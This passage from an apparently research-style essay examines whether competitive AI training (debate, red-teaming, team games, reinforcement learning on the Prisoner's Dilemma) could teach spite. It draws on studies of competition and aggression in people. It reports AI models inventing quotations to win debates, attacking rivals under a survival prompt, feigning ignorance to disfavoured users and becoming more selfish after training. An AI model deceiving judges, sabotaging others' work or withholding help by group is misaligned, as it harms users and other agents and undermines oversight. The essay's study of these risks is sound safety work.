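The fair judge commented on each round's proposals by criteria such as correctness and clarity. Its comments lowered the score on every task, but on the persuasion task the score was still more than twice as high as in an ordinary debate. The survival prompt also lowered the essays' factuality score from 0.50 to 0.26, and adding the judge raised it to 0.36. But accuracy on the fact-finding task fell from 24% in the ordinary debate to 20% under the survival prompt, and to 10% when the judge was added.

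The experiment didn't train the models, so it can't show that competition gives a model a lasting motive. It shows that these models can already behave like ruthless competitors and will do so when a prompt describes that kind of contest. Competitive training could reinforce that behavior without the models having to discover it first.

Boasting increased the most, ahead of inflammatory language and personal attacks, and a boast can raise one's own standing without lowering anyone else's. The prompt also combined a threat of removal with a statement that only one model could win. A self-interested model and a rank-seeking model would both have reason to compete hard under those rules, even if making the others lose was not itself a goal.

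### Whether safety work should keep these games

Macé and colleagues would replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where doing so would interfere with "adversarial alignment schemes like Debate". They accept this exception as a trade-off and do not claim that debate is free of the risk. A critic like Bob earns reward only when another system fails, so that failure is more than a proxy for reward.

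The case for debate is that honesty wins when the judge is good. If only true criticisms succeed, training reinforces the useful skill of finding faults, and the criticized debater loses only votes it didn't deserve. The argument therefore depends on how good judges are, and the evidence is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to people who weren't experts on the topic. The participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single advocate didn't help. AI judges improved much less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

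A judge has to be harder to fool in training than in a single debate, because the debaters get thousands of attempts to find its weaknesses. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that once debaters become more capable than the judge, the training signal can invert and reward sophisticated errors that sound plausible. Bob's invented quotations were roughly this kind of error. Carro and colleagues found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge therefore has to be less accurate than the debaters but still able to see through their tricks.

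Even a perfect judge could settle only whether debaters are honest, not whether they want their opponents to fail. An honest critic that wants Alice to fail and one that wants to win will find the same mistakes and earn the same reward, for the reason given earlier in the algebra of two-player games. A good judge does limit the methods that training reinforces, so any habit carried over from debate should do less damage.

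Developers could also make the critic less adversarial. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests a version in which the critic may agree with the solution, and finds that rebuttals add nothing to the critic's opening speech. But in Kenton and colleagues' early trials, neither allowing draws nor using a critic that didn't learn worked better than having no critic. They also tried rewarding Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favored. Bob improved only slowly, and this reward needs an answer key, which developers lack in the cases where they want debate. Making training less adversarial may weaken performance less in red-teaming. When Paulus and colleagues stopped training their attacker to get better at attacking, the share of attacks that succeeded against the defender rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on one benchmark, but from 8.5% to 16.6% on another.

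Separate weights look like the more promising precaution. If Alice and Bob were different networks, the developer could delete Bob and deploy Alice, which never attacks anyone in the two-step version. Kenton and colleagues note that using two networks would double the memory the weights take up.

These experiments didn't include the measurements needed to tell whether the precaution is necessary. Kenton and colleagues tracked accuracy, reward and the judge's reliability, and left effects on deception and scheming to future work. The three red-teaming studies checked whether their models had become less capable, and two also checked whether they refused too much. None of them tested how a trained model treats another agent when there is no judge to persuade. One simple check would be to give the network that played Bob a colleague's correct solution, outside any debate, and ask for an honest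 review. If it invented faults more often than a copy trained only as Alice, the critic's habits would have carried over from the debate game. A harder check would be to let it damage the colleague's work when doing so would also make its own work worse. If it did, a leftover habit of faultfinding wouldn't explain the behavior.

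## Team against team

In a team game, an agent gains when its teammates do well and when its opponents do badly. A motive to harm everybody would make winning harder, because the agent would also harm its own side. Team competition is therefore more likely to teach group-specific spite than general spite. Macé and colleagues think that wanting to impose large harms on outsiders is more common in people than wanting to harm others in general. They expect the closest parallel in AI training to arise when agents belong to groups and either compete for scarce resources or are selected for how well their group does relative to others.

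### One reward for helping and harming

OpenAI Five was a program for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a setting called *team spirit*, written τ, which controls how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and its team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

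(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄ − (the enemy team's average).

At τ = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Subtracting the enemy's average makes the two teams' rewards add up to zero. The formula gives these weights to a point earned by each party:

| Team spirit | Hero's own point | Each teammate's point | Each enemy's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **0.3** | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
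| **1** | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. It started low so that each hero got clearer feedback about its own actions.

Suppose a hero can give up 1 point either to earn a teammate 3 points or to make an enemy lose 3. At τ = 0.3, helping the teammate changes the hero's reward by −0.58 and harming the enemy changes it by −0.16, so training discourages both. At τ = 1, either choice increases the reward by 0.4. Raising τ therefore makes it worthwhile to sacrifice points to harm an enemy as well as to help a teammate. The weight on the enemy's points stays at −0.2, but the weight on the hero's own points falls, so the spite weight β in the reward rises from 0.26 to 1.

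Both lessons can come from the same update. If a hero rescues a teammate by driving off an attacker, the reward that follows strengthens whatever led the hero to help its teammate and whatever led it to fight the attacker.

OpenAI also had to decide which events earn points. These are some of them:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| **Winning the game** | +5 | Every hero on the team |
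| **Destroying an enemy barracks** | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| **Gaining a unit of gold** | +0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| **Dying** | −1 | The hero that dies |
| **Killing an enemy hero** | −0.6 | The killer |
| **Denying** | +0.15 | The hero that does it |

OpenAI penalized kills to offset the large amounts of gold and experience they bring, which also earn points, and not to encourage mercy. The killed hero loses a point, which lowers its team's average and so adds 0.2 to the reward of every hero on the other side. Denying means killing a minor unit on one's own side so that the enemy can't benefit from killing it. Of all the events on the list, it comes closest to being rewarded for depriving somebody else.

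OpenAI chose these events because they tend to lead to victory, but teamwork did not depend on them. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only wins and losses. The agents learned much more slowly, but they still beat a hand-written program consistently and appeared to coordinate their fights late in the game.

### Playing with strangers

In training, copies of the same network controlled all five heroes on OpenAI Five's team. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

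OpenAI (2019) also let people control some of the heroes on Five's team, and was surprised at how well this worked without extra training. It called the result a "rudimentary ability" to be a teammate. One player said that the hero Viper "gave his life for me at some point". The reward explains why a hero might do this. At τ = 1, any hero's death takes 0.2 points from each of the five, so a hero loses no more when it dies than when a teammate does. Five evidently treated the death of a hero controlled by a person the same way, although one anecdote can't show how reliably it did so.

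DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag had more practice with unfamiliar partners. In this game, two teams try to carry each other's flag home, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents in games of two against two (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). For each game, they picked four agents of similar skill and divided them into teams at random.

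The agents' rewards also evolved. Each agent had its own table of points for 13 events, and weaker agents periodically copied a stronger agent's table and policy, with small random changes to the table. During training, the points for picking up the flag fell, while the points for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Selection for winning had increased the reward for setting opponents back. This resembles the route to spite in which harm is a direct proxy for success, except that here the reward itself came to give harm more weight. These changes don't show whether the agents came to value tagging for its own sake, because tagging an opponent was nearly always useful.

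When Jaderberg and colleagues removed the opponents, pairs of agents still collected 37 flags per match on average. Pairs trained specifically for matches without opponents collected 44, and scripted bots collected 14. The agents therefore did not need opponents present to work together, but this test could not measure whether they would harm opponents.

The agents also played with people, in a tournament with 40 human players. Teams of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner. *Capture the Flag* (2019), DeepMind's later account of the project, adds that participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Midway through training, the agents often followed their teammates around, but they mostly stopped as they learned to divide the work.

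Earlier programs for RoboCup, a simulated football league, also combined teamwork with learning. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that those teams relied on hand-engineering and central control, so the teams' cooperation is weaker evidence about what AI systems learn from competition.

In both projects, the agents treated a person as a teammate or an opponent depending on which side the game put that person on. This is encouraging for cooperation, but it also means that anyone could be an opponent. Neither project tested how the agents would treat a bystander, or a former opponent after the match.

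### Opponents by role and by identity

Shuffling the teams discourages an agent from always working against the same agent. When four Capture the Flag agents split into random pairs, any two of them are teammates one time in three. An agent that always tried to frustrate one particular agent would hurt its own side in a third of the games they shared. Training should instead favor a rule such as "obstruct whoever is on the other team in the current game". OpenAI Five had similar variety, because its network played both sides and the heroes changed from game to game.

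When teams are fixed, the reward can't distinguish between opposing whoever is on the other team and opposing those particular agents. Suppose coding agent A always competes alongside agent C against agent B. "Obstruct the other team" and "obstruct B" earn A the same reward in every game. So does "obstruct agents made by B's developer", if that developer also made all of B's teammates. The teams were also fixed in the Robbers Cave experiment, which set two groups of boys at a summer camp against each other.

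The two kinds of training lead to different predictions for the company server in the first section. If A trained in shuffled teams and learned a role, it should leave B's files alone during routine maintenance. It might damage them if somebody described the job as a contest against B, but it would do the same to a stranger's files if the stranger were the opponent. If A trained in fixed teams and learned an identity, it might damage B's files even without a contest, but spare the stranger's. It should also be slow to help B if the two later have to work together. If A had a general drive to harm, the stranger's files would be at risk too, and perhaps C's.

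Shuffling teams should prevent lasting feuds, but it also gives an agent practice at turning on anyone, including a former partner, as soon as they are labeled an opponent.

### When hostility to outsiders is stable

Evolutionary models show how loyalty to a group and hostility to outsiders can support each other. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of 26 people. Each person is either an altruist or not, and either hostile to other groups ("parochial") or tolerant. Both altruism and parochialism lower a person's own payoff. An altruist contributes 0.01 to a common pool and gets back less than 0.001 from that contribution. A parochial person misses out on peaceful dealings with another group, which can be worth up to 0.026.

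War can make up for these losses. Only parochial altruists fight, since the others either don't want a fight or won't risk their lives for the group. Under the rules in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, if half of one group and 30% of the other are fighters, a hostile meeting turns into a war 20% of the time. The group with more fighters wins 60% of those wars, and the rest end in a draw. In every war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. After a defeat, half of the losing group's survivors die too, and the winners' children replace them.

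The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. Either about 15% of people have each trait and wars are rare, or about 85% do and most meetings between groups are hostile. Neither trait can spread without the other. Larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, so parochial altruists become less common. Hostility to outsiders is therefore stable only if groups differ enough, and fight often enough, for success in war to outweigh what fighters lose within their own group.

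By analogy, a developer who keeps teams together and copies whole winning teams would create better conditions for this trait than one who moves agents between teams. The analogy is loose because the model covers inherited traits, not networks that learn from reward. Choi and Bowles also say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist. They add that teaching can redirect or override parochialism in people.

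In *Evolutionarily stable in-group favoritism and out-group spite in intergroup conflict*, Konrad and Morath (2012) apply Schaffer's definition of evolutionary stability (see the section on rankings) to a conflict between two groups. They find a set of stable combinations of altruism within the group and spite towards the other group, in which more altruism can make up for less spite.

A simple contest between two teams of n players shows why. Every member of the winning team receives the same prize, and each player can give up some of its own payoff to raise its team's chance of winning. A player puts a weight of α on each teammate's payoff and a spite weight of β on each opponent's loss. When it raises its team's chance, its n − 1 teammates each gain as much from the higher chance as it does, and its n opponents each lose that amount. The player therefore values the improvement at 1 + α(n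 − 1) + βn times its own gain from it.

Selection compares the player with the average of the other 2n − 1 players. That average falls by 1/(2n − 1) of the player's gain, because there is one more loser than winner among them. The player makes exactly the effort that selection favors when

α(n − 1) + βn = 1/(2n − 1).

For teams of two, this becomes α + 2β = 1/3. In this contest, the stable weight on spite towards outsiders falls as loyalty rises, from 1/6 for a player with no loyalty to its teammate to zero for one with α = 1/3. All the stable combinations lead to the same effort, so we can't tell from a player's effort whether it comes from loyalty or spite.

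*Intergroup Conflict as a By-Product of Parochial Prosociality* examines whether conflicts between groups of people can arise in a similar way, because people care about prosperity and fairness within their own group and harm outsiders as a side effect. A tester could distinguish team loyalty from a motive to harm opponents by giving a trained agent a chance to harm an opponent without helping its team, since loyalty alone would give it no reason to do so.

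### Language models trained to take sides

Two experiments on language models tested whether partiality on a trivial subject spreads to more serious ones. In the first, researchers trained one version of the open model Qwen3-14B to agree with users who shared its taste in fruit and contradict users who didn't. They then gave it philosophy questions from users who shared or opposed its taste in films. Over three training runs, its answers did not differ significantly from those of the original model. Because the test changed both the kind of preference and the kind of question, it is unclear which change kept the habit from carrying over.

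That version had seen equal numbers of agreeing and contradicting answers. When three quarters of the examples were contradictions, the model failed to learn the distinction and agreed less with everyone. Its agreement rate fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste, and from 72.0% to 67.0% with users who didn't. This experiment involved no opponents, but it may be relevant to competition. A model that meets mostly opponents in training might learn to treat everyone the same way, whereas a more balanced mixture would teach it to distinguish opponents from others.

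Another version learned to help users who shared its taste and to refuse other users or answer them vaguely. Here the researchers saw the behavior carry over to politics to some extent. When the prompt said that the model strongly supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number ending in 5, even though 5 was one of the options. The effect disappeared when the prompt only hinted at the user's party. The researchers relied on examples rather than systematic measurement, so this is weak evidence that partiality can spread beyond the trait used in training.

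In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to name a favorite sports team. One copy learned from 98 examples with teams from coastal US states, and the other learned from 99 examples with teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Terry then asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

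Both copies changed, but mostly in the same way. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, and they also supported abortion. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always answered 9. Terry suggests that the training may just have taught the models to express opinions, since the original usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal copy once answered, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third copy to name a favorite color would help show whether sport contributed to the changes.

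These results count against the idea that training a model to take sides always makes it broadly tribal. But in both experiments the models learned by imitating written answers, and they never gained from another party's loss. The fruit experiment taught a model to withhold help, which is milder than damaging someone's work, and the sports experiment didn't even teach hostility to rival teams. Competition might have a weaker effect, because partiality would be only a by-product of learning to win, or a stronger one, because a model would practice for much longer and reward would reinforce its own reasons for attacking the other side. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same team games, one against fixed opponents and one in shuffled teams, and then ask each to help its former opponents with ordinary work.

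## Does competition make people aggressive outside it?

Randomly assigning people to compete has a small average effect on how they treat others, although a few small studies report large effects. The section on rankings covered sabotage inside tournaments, where harming a rival can improve a competitor's own result. The studies below measure how people behave after a contest or away from it, often toward someone who was never their opponent.

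People who choose to take up boxing may have been more aggressive all along, so comparing them with people who don't box can't by itself show that boxing made them aggressive. If an experimenter instead decides by lottery who competes, any later difference between the groups must come from the competition or from chance.

### Forty-five versions of one experiment

The largest randomized evidence comes from *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023). Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment to test whether competition affects moral behavior. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned each of 18,123 people to one design and to its competitive or noncompetitive version.

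Competition made behavior worse by 0.086 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. This effect is small. If one person were picked at random from each version, the competitor would behave worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied across the designs by much more than chance would explain. If the designs' true effects follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams rated highest gave no clear evidence of an average effect in either direction.

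Only 19 of these 45 designs measured spillover. In the other 26, bad behavior could help a person win. For example, participants in one design reported how many puzzles they had solved, and earned a bonus for reporting more than somebody else. In the 19 spillover designs, the behavior had no effect on the contest. In one, groups of 25 people raced to position sliders on a screen for a £10 prize, then each person decided how much of 50p to give to charity. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between the two sets of designs, but they had little statistical power to detect one.

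Most teams also measured dishonesty or stinginess rather than harm. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, and 18 measured generosity to charities or other participants. A person who keeps more money after competing may simply care more about money. One design came closer to a test for spite. Groups of four did a coding task, and in the competitive version they received symbolic medals by rank. Each member could then pay one unit of play money to raise or lower the others' holdings by up to 30 units. But the outcome was the average change, so a lower figure could mean that competitors gave less rather than that they destroyed more.

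### Cheating after a win

In Schurr and Ritov's *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (2016), students competed in pairs on a visual task and then played an unrelated dice game with somebody new. Each player rolled two dice under a cup, checked the roll through a hole that nobody else could see through, and took one shekel per spot from a packet of 12. The rest went to another student. Honest players would take 7 shekels on average. According to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *The Science Behind Dishonesty*, winners of the visual task claimed almost 9 and losers about 6.5.

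Schurr and Ritov found the effect only when winning meant doing better than another person. Winning by luck or reaching a personal goal didn't produce it. They suggested that beating somebody makes people feel entitled to more.

The result has not held up well. Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022), in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?*, point out that the original comparison group had only 23 dice-rollers and that people weren't randomly assigned to it or to the competition. They repeated the experiment with 259 students, randomly assigned to win, lose or do the first task without competing. Accomplices fixed the outcome by deliberately scoring zero or full marks. An honest group would have taken £1.75 each from the dice game on average. Winners took £2.13, losers £2.04 and students who hadn't competed £2.03, and the differences between the three groups were well within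 chance.

A second experiment, in which 275 students reported ten coin flips online, also found cheating in every group and no significant difference between the groups. One remaining difference from the original is that Schurr and Ritov's winners cheated people who had sat in the room without playing, and so might have thought them less deserving. Colman and colleagues reply that an effect that depends on this would apply only in very unusual circumstances.

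Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about spite, because the winners kept the money they took. A better test would compare how much winners cheat another participant with how much they cheat the experimenter. Colman and colleagues made that comparison only among people who hadn't competed, and found no significant difference.

### Hot sauce for a stranger

Researchers studying video games have struggled to distinguish harm as a means from harm as an end. In their most common test of aggression, a participant believes he is racing another person to press a button, and the winner of each round chooses how loud a noise to blast at the loser. A loud blast might be aggressive, or it might be a way to slow the opponent down in the next round.

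Adachi and Willoughby (2011), in *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, used hot sauce to measure aggression. After playing a game, participants were told about a fictitious stranger down the hall who disliked spicy food. They chose one of four sauces, with no reward for choosing a hotter one, and poured as much as they liked into a cup, believing that the stranger would have to drink all of it.

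In the first experiment, 42 students played either a sword-fighting game or a racing game that players had rated as equally competitive. Violence made no difference to the sauce. In the second, 60 students each played one of four games, with 15 students per game. Players rated the games for competition and violence on scales from 1 to 7. The sauce score adds the sauce's hotness and amount, and an average score is zero.

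| Game | Competition | Violence | Sauce score | Change in heart rate (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One-on-one fighting** | 6.1 | 5.2 | +0.90 | +11.5 |
| **Racing** | 5.4 | 1.3 | +0.79 | +2.0 |
| **Shooting zombies** | 3.1 | 5.9 | −0.78 | −1.5 |
| **Rolling a marble through mazes** | 1.4 | 1.1 | −0.91 | +0.8 |

People who had just raced computer-controlled rivals in a video game gave a stranger more hot sauce, or hotter sauce, than people who had been shooting zombies. This is the best evidence in this literature for something like a drive to harm, because the stranger had no part in the race and the players gained nothing by the harm.

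I would still not put much weight on the size of the result, because it converts to roughly 1.3 standard deviations, about 15 times the average in the 45 designs.

 

With only 15 people per game, an estimate that large is probably too high. Participants also gave up nothing to cause the harm, so the experiment can't show that anyone would have caused it at their own expense.

Adachi and Willoughby suggest physical arousal as one explanation, because only the two most competitive games raised players' heart rates. But the fighting game raised them far more than the racing game did, and the sauce scores for the two games were nearly the same, so arousal can't fully explain the result. Frustration with an opponent is another possible explanation. Participants poured the sauce two or three minutes after playing, and earlier research had found that violent games affect aggression for five to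 ten minutes. Nobody tested whether these players were still more aggressive the next day.

Results from other experiments are mixed. Dowsett and Jackson, in *The effect of violence and competition within video games on aggression*, gave 64 people one of four versions of the same game, to avoid comparing games that differ in other ways. Competition made players feel more aggressive, especially if they lost, but it didn't make them act more aggressively. Dowsett and Jackson caution that they measured aggressive behavior with a noise-blast test, and only after a delay. Hawk and Ridge (2019), in *Effects of Competition in Violent and Nonviolent Video Games on Aggressive/Prosocial Behavior*, found more aggression after competition, whether or not the game was violent. Outside the laboratory, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*,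 found that longer play had no measurable effect on aggressive feelings.

### Years of fighting sports

Twelve minutes of play is a poor substitute for long training. Combat sports are a closer comparison because people practice defeating an opponent several times a week for years, but people are rarely assigned to them at random, so any difference in aggression could predate the training.

*Martial arts training and aggressive behavior in children and adolescents* (Deng, Ma and Luo, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of martial arts programs with 1,352 young people. Only two of them assigned participants at random. One, in Hong Kong, found less aggression after ten weekly lessons in Chinese martial arts, but the reviewers judged it to have a high risk of bias. The other, in Australia, found no significant improvement after ten weeks of taekwondo. Of the six studies that included judo, two reported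 more aggression, two less and two no change.

How people teach a sport might matter more than whether it has opponents. One small study in the review, of 34 teenage boys, found that aggressiveness fell after taekwondo and rose after a modern martial arts program. But across the 11 studies, Deng and colleagues found no clear division between programs that stressed discipline and those that stressed combat.

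*Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combined nine studies that compared a sports program with a control group. The programs reduced aggression by 0.37 standard deviations. Noncontact sports reduced it by 0.65, while high-contact sports had no clear effect. This difference is weak evidence against high-contact sports, because one of the five "noncontact" programs was yoga with mindfulness training and another included two hours of martial arts a week. Without the yoga study, the overall reduction falls to 0.23 and is no longer statistically significant.

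Yang and colleagues also describe a Swedish study that followed students at martial arts academies for five months. Aggression rose slightly among 63 students of mixed martial arts and fell among 50 students of Brazilian jiu-jitsu. Both groups trained to beat an opponent, so competition alone can't explain the opposite results. The students had also picked their own sport, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

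The best-known evidence of lasting harm is a Norwegian study of 477 boys, in which Endresen and Olweus (2005) concluded that boxing, wrestling, weightlifting and martial arts increased antisocial behavior outside sport. The study followed the same boys over time, which helps rule out the idea that the sports merely attracted boys who were already antisocial, though less well than random assignment would. But weightlifting involves no hitting, and the boys' nonviolent misconduct also increased. Both facts suggest that the company and attitudes in the gym mattered at least as much as practice at beating opponents.

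Studies of sport in general have the same difficulty. MomsTeam, a website about youth sports, reports on a 2007 analysis of nearly 100,000 American students in which football players were almost 40% more likely than non-athletes to get into a serious fight off the field. But HealthDay's *Want to avoid having a troublesome teen?* (2025) describes a study in which boys who regularly played organized sport between the ages of 6 and 10 later showed fewer signs of defiance, though the researchers saw no such pattern in girls. Families choose whether a child plays, and coaches choose whom to keep, so neither result isolates the effect of competition.

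Dropout can also distort findings. *Aggression in crime and sports* cites a finding that martial arts students with higher belts are less aggressive. Training may have calmed them, or the more aggressive students may have quit before earning a high belt.

### Habits from other games and from work

Habits can carry over to new situations even when they no longer benefit the person. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, had people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. For some, each game was likely to continue for many rounds, so cooperation earned more. For others, games usually ended quickly, so betrayal earned more. Everyone then played one-off games with strangers. People who had played the long games gave more, trusted more and were more willing to punish selfishness, although none of this earned them more money. The effect appeared mainly among people who tended to rely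 on intuition.

This randomized experiment shows that rewards in one game can change how people behave in another, but it doesn't show that a game can teach spite. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't zero-sum, and people who have learned that cooperation goes unrewarded may just look after themselves. To test for spite, the experimenters would have had to let people pay to reduce a stranger's earnings.

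Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) studied much longer exposure among Brazilian fishermen. Those who fish on a lake mostly work alone, while those who fish at sea work in crews. The researchers asked both groups to throw balls into a bucket and let them choose between a fixed payment per success and a contest against another person. The lake fishermen chose to compete far more often, and the difference appeared only as the fishermen gained experience on the job.

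Geography largely determined how these men worked, so self-selection is less of a concern than it is in boxing gyms. But choosing to compete suggests only that someone likes competition, is confident or, at most, wants to rank above others. People can enjoy a contest without wishing their opponent harm. Working alone is also different from working against others.

### The boys at Robbers Cave

The most famous experiment on competition and hostility took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues divided 22 boys aged about eleven into two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and had them compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. Later the staff arranged problems that neither group could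 solve alone, such as getting the water supply working again, and the hostility declined.

The raids happened outside the official games, so the aggression did spill over to some extent. But the boys targeted a rival group, so their behavior was closer to spite toward that group than to a general wish to harm. They had no reason to attack strangers, and nobody tested whether they would.

Later critics have questioned how much of the hostility came from the competition. The experiment had no comparison camp in which two groups lived side by side without a tournament, and the researchers posed as camp staff and could influence events. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the writer Gina Perry uses Sherif's archives to describe an earlier camp, in New York State in 1953, where the staff tried to provoke a feud. The boys had become friends before the staff split them up. They refused to turn on each other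 and began to suspect the adults. Robbers Cave is therefore better evidence that adults can create hostility with the help of a contest than that a contest alone is enough.

### Bracketed morality

One reason competition doesn't spill over more may be that people treat a game as a separate place with its own rules. The psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields called this *bracketed morality*. For example, a player who would never hurt a classmate to get a better grade might see nothing wrong with intimidating an opponent to win a match. In the 1980s, Bredemeier and Shields interviewed high school and college students about moral dilemmas and found that they reasoned in a more self-centered way about dilemmas set in sport than about those set in everyday life.

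Bredemeier and Shields argued that this happens because a match is short, its results matter little elsewhere, and players can leave some of the responsibility for keeping people safe to the rules and referees. Players can therefore set aside their usual concern for others during a match, on the understanding that everyone will return to it afterwards.

This is the closest human counterpart to a game-bound strategy, but the two can fail in different ways. An athlete knows the match has ended even if the scoreboard is still lit, while the scoreboard alone could trigger a trained policy's competitive behavior.

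The interviews also measured how people reason, which can differ from what they do. Rutten and colleagues (2011) note that young athletes show high rates of both helpful and antisocial behavior, so conduct in sport isn't simply worse than conduct elsewhere. But people can apply the moral standards of a game too widely. For example, a salesman who comes to see the whole market as a game may feel free to treat customers as he once treated opponents.

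### From people to networks

Some of what happens to people after a contest has no obvious equivalent in a neural network. A go program doesn't have a racing heart, and once training has fixed its parameters, it carries nothing from one match to the next unless its designers give it a memory. Hormones may also matter in people, and Wu, Blue and Clark (2017) discuss testosterone in a commentary on Schurr and Ritov's experiment.

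A language model's situation is most like the minutes after a match when text from the match is still in its input. A model that has just read about its own humiliating defeat might be rude to the next person in the conversation, because human writing contains many examples of people who lose and then treat others badly. A new conversation would not include that text. The hot-sauce result is therefore a better guide to how a model might behave late in a competitive session than to how training has changed its parameters.

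Training a network has more in common with the fishermen's years on the lake or the boys' years in the gym, but the evidence on the fishermen is about a taste for competition, and self-selection confuses the results for the boys. People also differ from a network trained only on zero-sum games because they spend most of their time outside contests. In the earlier calculation about how training assigns credit, adding choices in which harm brought no advantage turned the weight on harm negative. People face such choices every day; a boxer who hits a colleague, for example, loses his job. The small average effect in people is roughly what one would expect from competition mixed with many other experiences, so it is weak evidence about a policy that has only ever competed.

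An agent trained from scratch on one game has no life outside it, so it also has no everyday morality to bracket, that is, to set aside during play and return to afterwards. A language model may have absorbed one from human writing. Parents, coaches and teammates teach athletes the limits of bracketing by objecting when they get it wrong. In self-play, the agent meets only an opponent, which does not object to its conduct.

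## Language models after competitive training

The experiments closest to a direct test trained language models to do well at someone else's expense. Some models became more selfish, and others became more deceptive. The best test for a drive to harm is whether a model will accept a loss to make another party lose more. Only one of the experiments tested a trained model for this, and it used only a questionnaire.

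### Where the models start

Language models are fairly cooperative before competitive training, though not in every setting. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) cite research in which several models tended not to defect first in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated much as people do. But some models in neuralFOMO's point-allocation games chose whatever maximized their lead, and in the Hunger Game Debate a threatening prompt made leading models boast and attack each other. A trained model's behavior is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training unless we know how the same model behaved before training, under the same prompt.

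Psychologists often describe such choices by an angle called *Social Value Orientation*. A person picks any point on a circle, where the horizontal position is their own payoff and the vertical position is the average payoff of the others. A purely self-interested person picks the point at 0°. A positive angle means giving up some payoff to help the others, and a negative angle means giving some up to hurt them. If an agent maximizes its own payoff minus β times the others' average payoff, the tangent of its angle is −β. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the usual boundaries between categories, each of which corresponds to a spite weight β.

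| Category | Angle | Spite weight β |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | Above 57.15° | Below −1.55 |
| **Prosocial** | 22.45° to 57.15° | −1.55 to −0.41 |
| **Individualistic** | −12.04° to 22.45° | −0.41 to 0.21 |
| **Competitive** | Below −12.04° | Above 0.21 |

The "individualistic" category includes some mild spite. An agent with β = 0.1 belongs in it, although it would give up 1 point to make someone else lose 11.

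Models can also act out an orientation on request. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* assigned models an orientation, given as an angle with an explanation, before they played a resource-trading game. Models with selfish orientations asked for more than they offered far more often than prosocial ones did. A competitive answer on a questionnaire might therefore reflect a role that the prompt suggested rather than an effect of training.

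### Learning to exploit a cooperative partner

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximize a model's payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect. On three tests outside that game, it was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the same model before training.

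This is the best evidence in this section that training on a narrow contest can change how a language model treats other parties outside that contest. But the tests were also about dividing rewards and rivalry, so the model may have treated them as similar to the training game. A model that keeps more money in a questionnaire won't necessarily behave differently while maintaining a server.

The three tests also differ in how well they can detect spite. One was the Dictator Game, in which a player divides a sum of money with somebody who has no say. The payoffs add up to a constant, so, as in a zero-sum game, every agent with β above −1 keeps everything. A model that gives less after training has become less kind, but its choice can't show whether it has become self-interested or spiteful.

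Respondents to the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire rate how far they agree with statements about themselves. The questionnaire's rivalry half covers, among other things, wanting one's rivals to fail. That is close to a description of spite, but a model gives up nothing by agreeing with a statement, and a model that seeks a high rank would also benefit from its rivals' failure.

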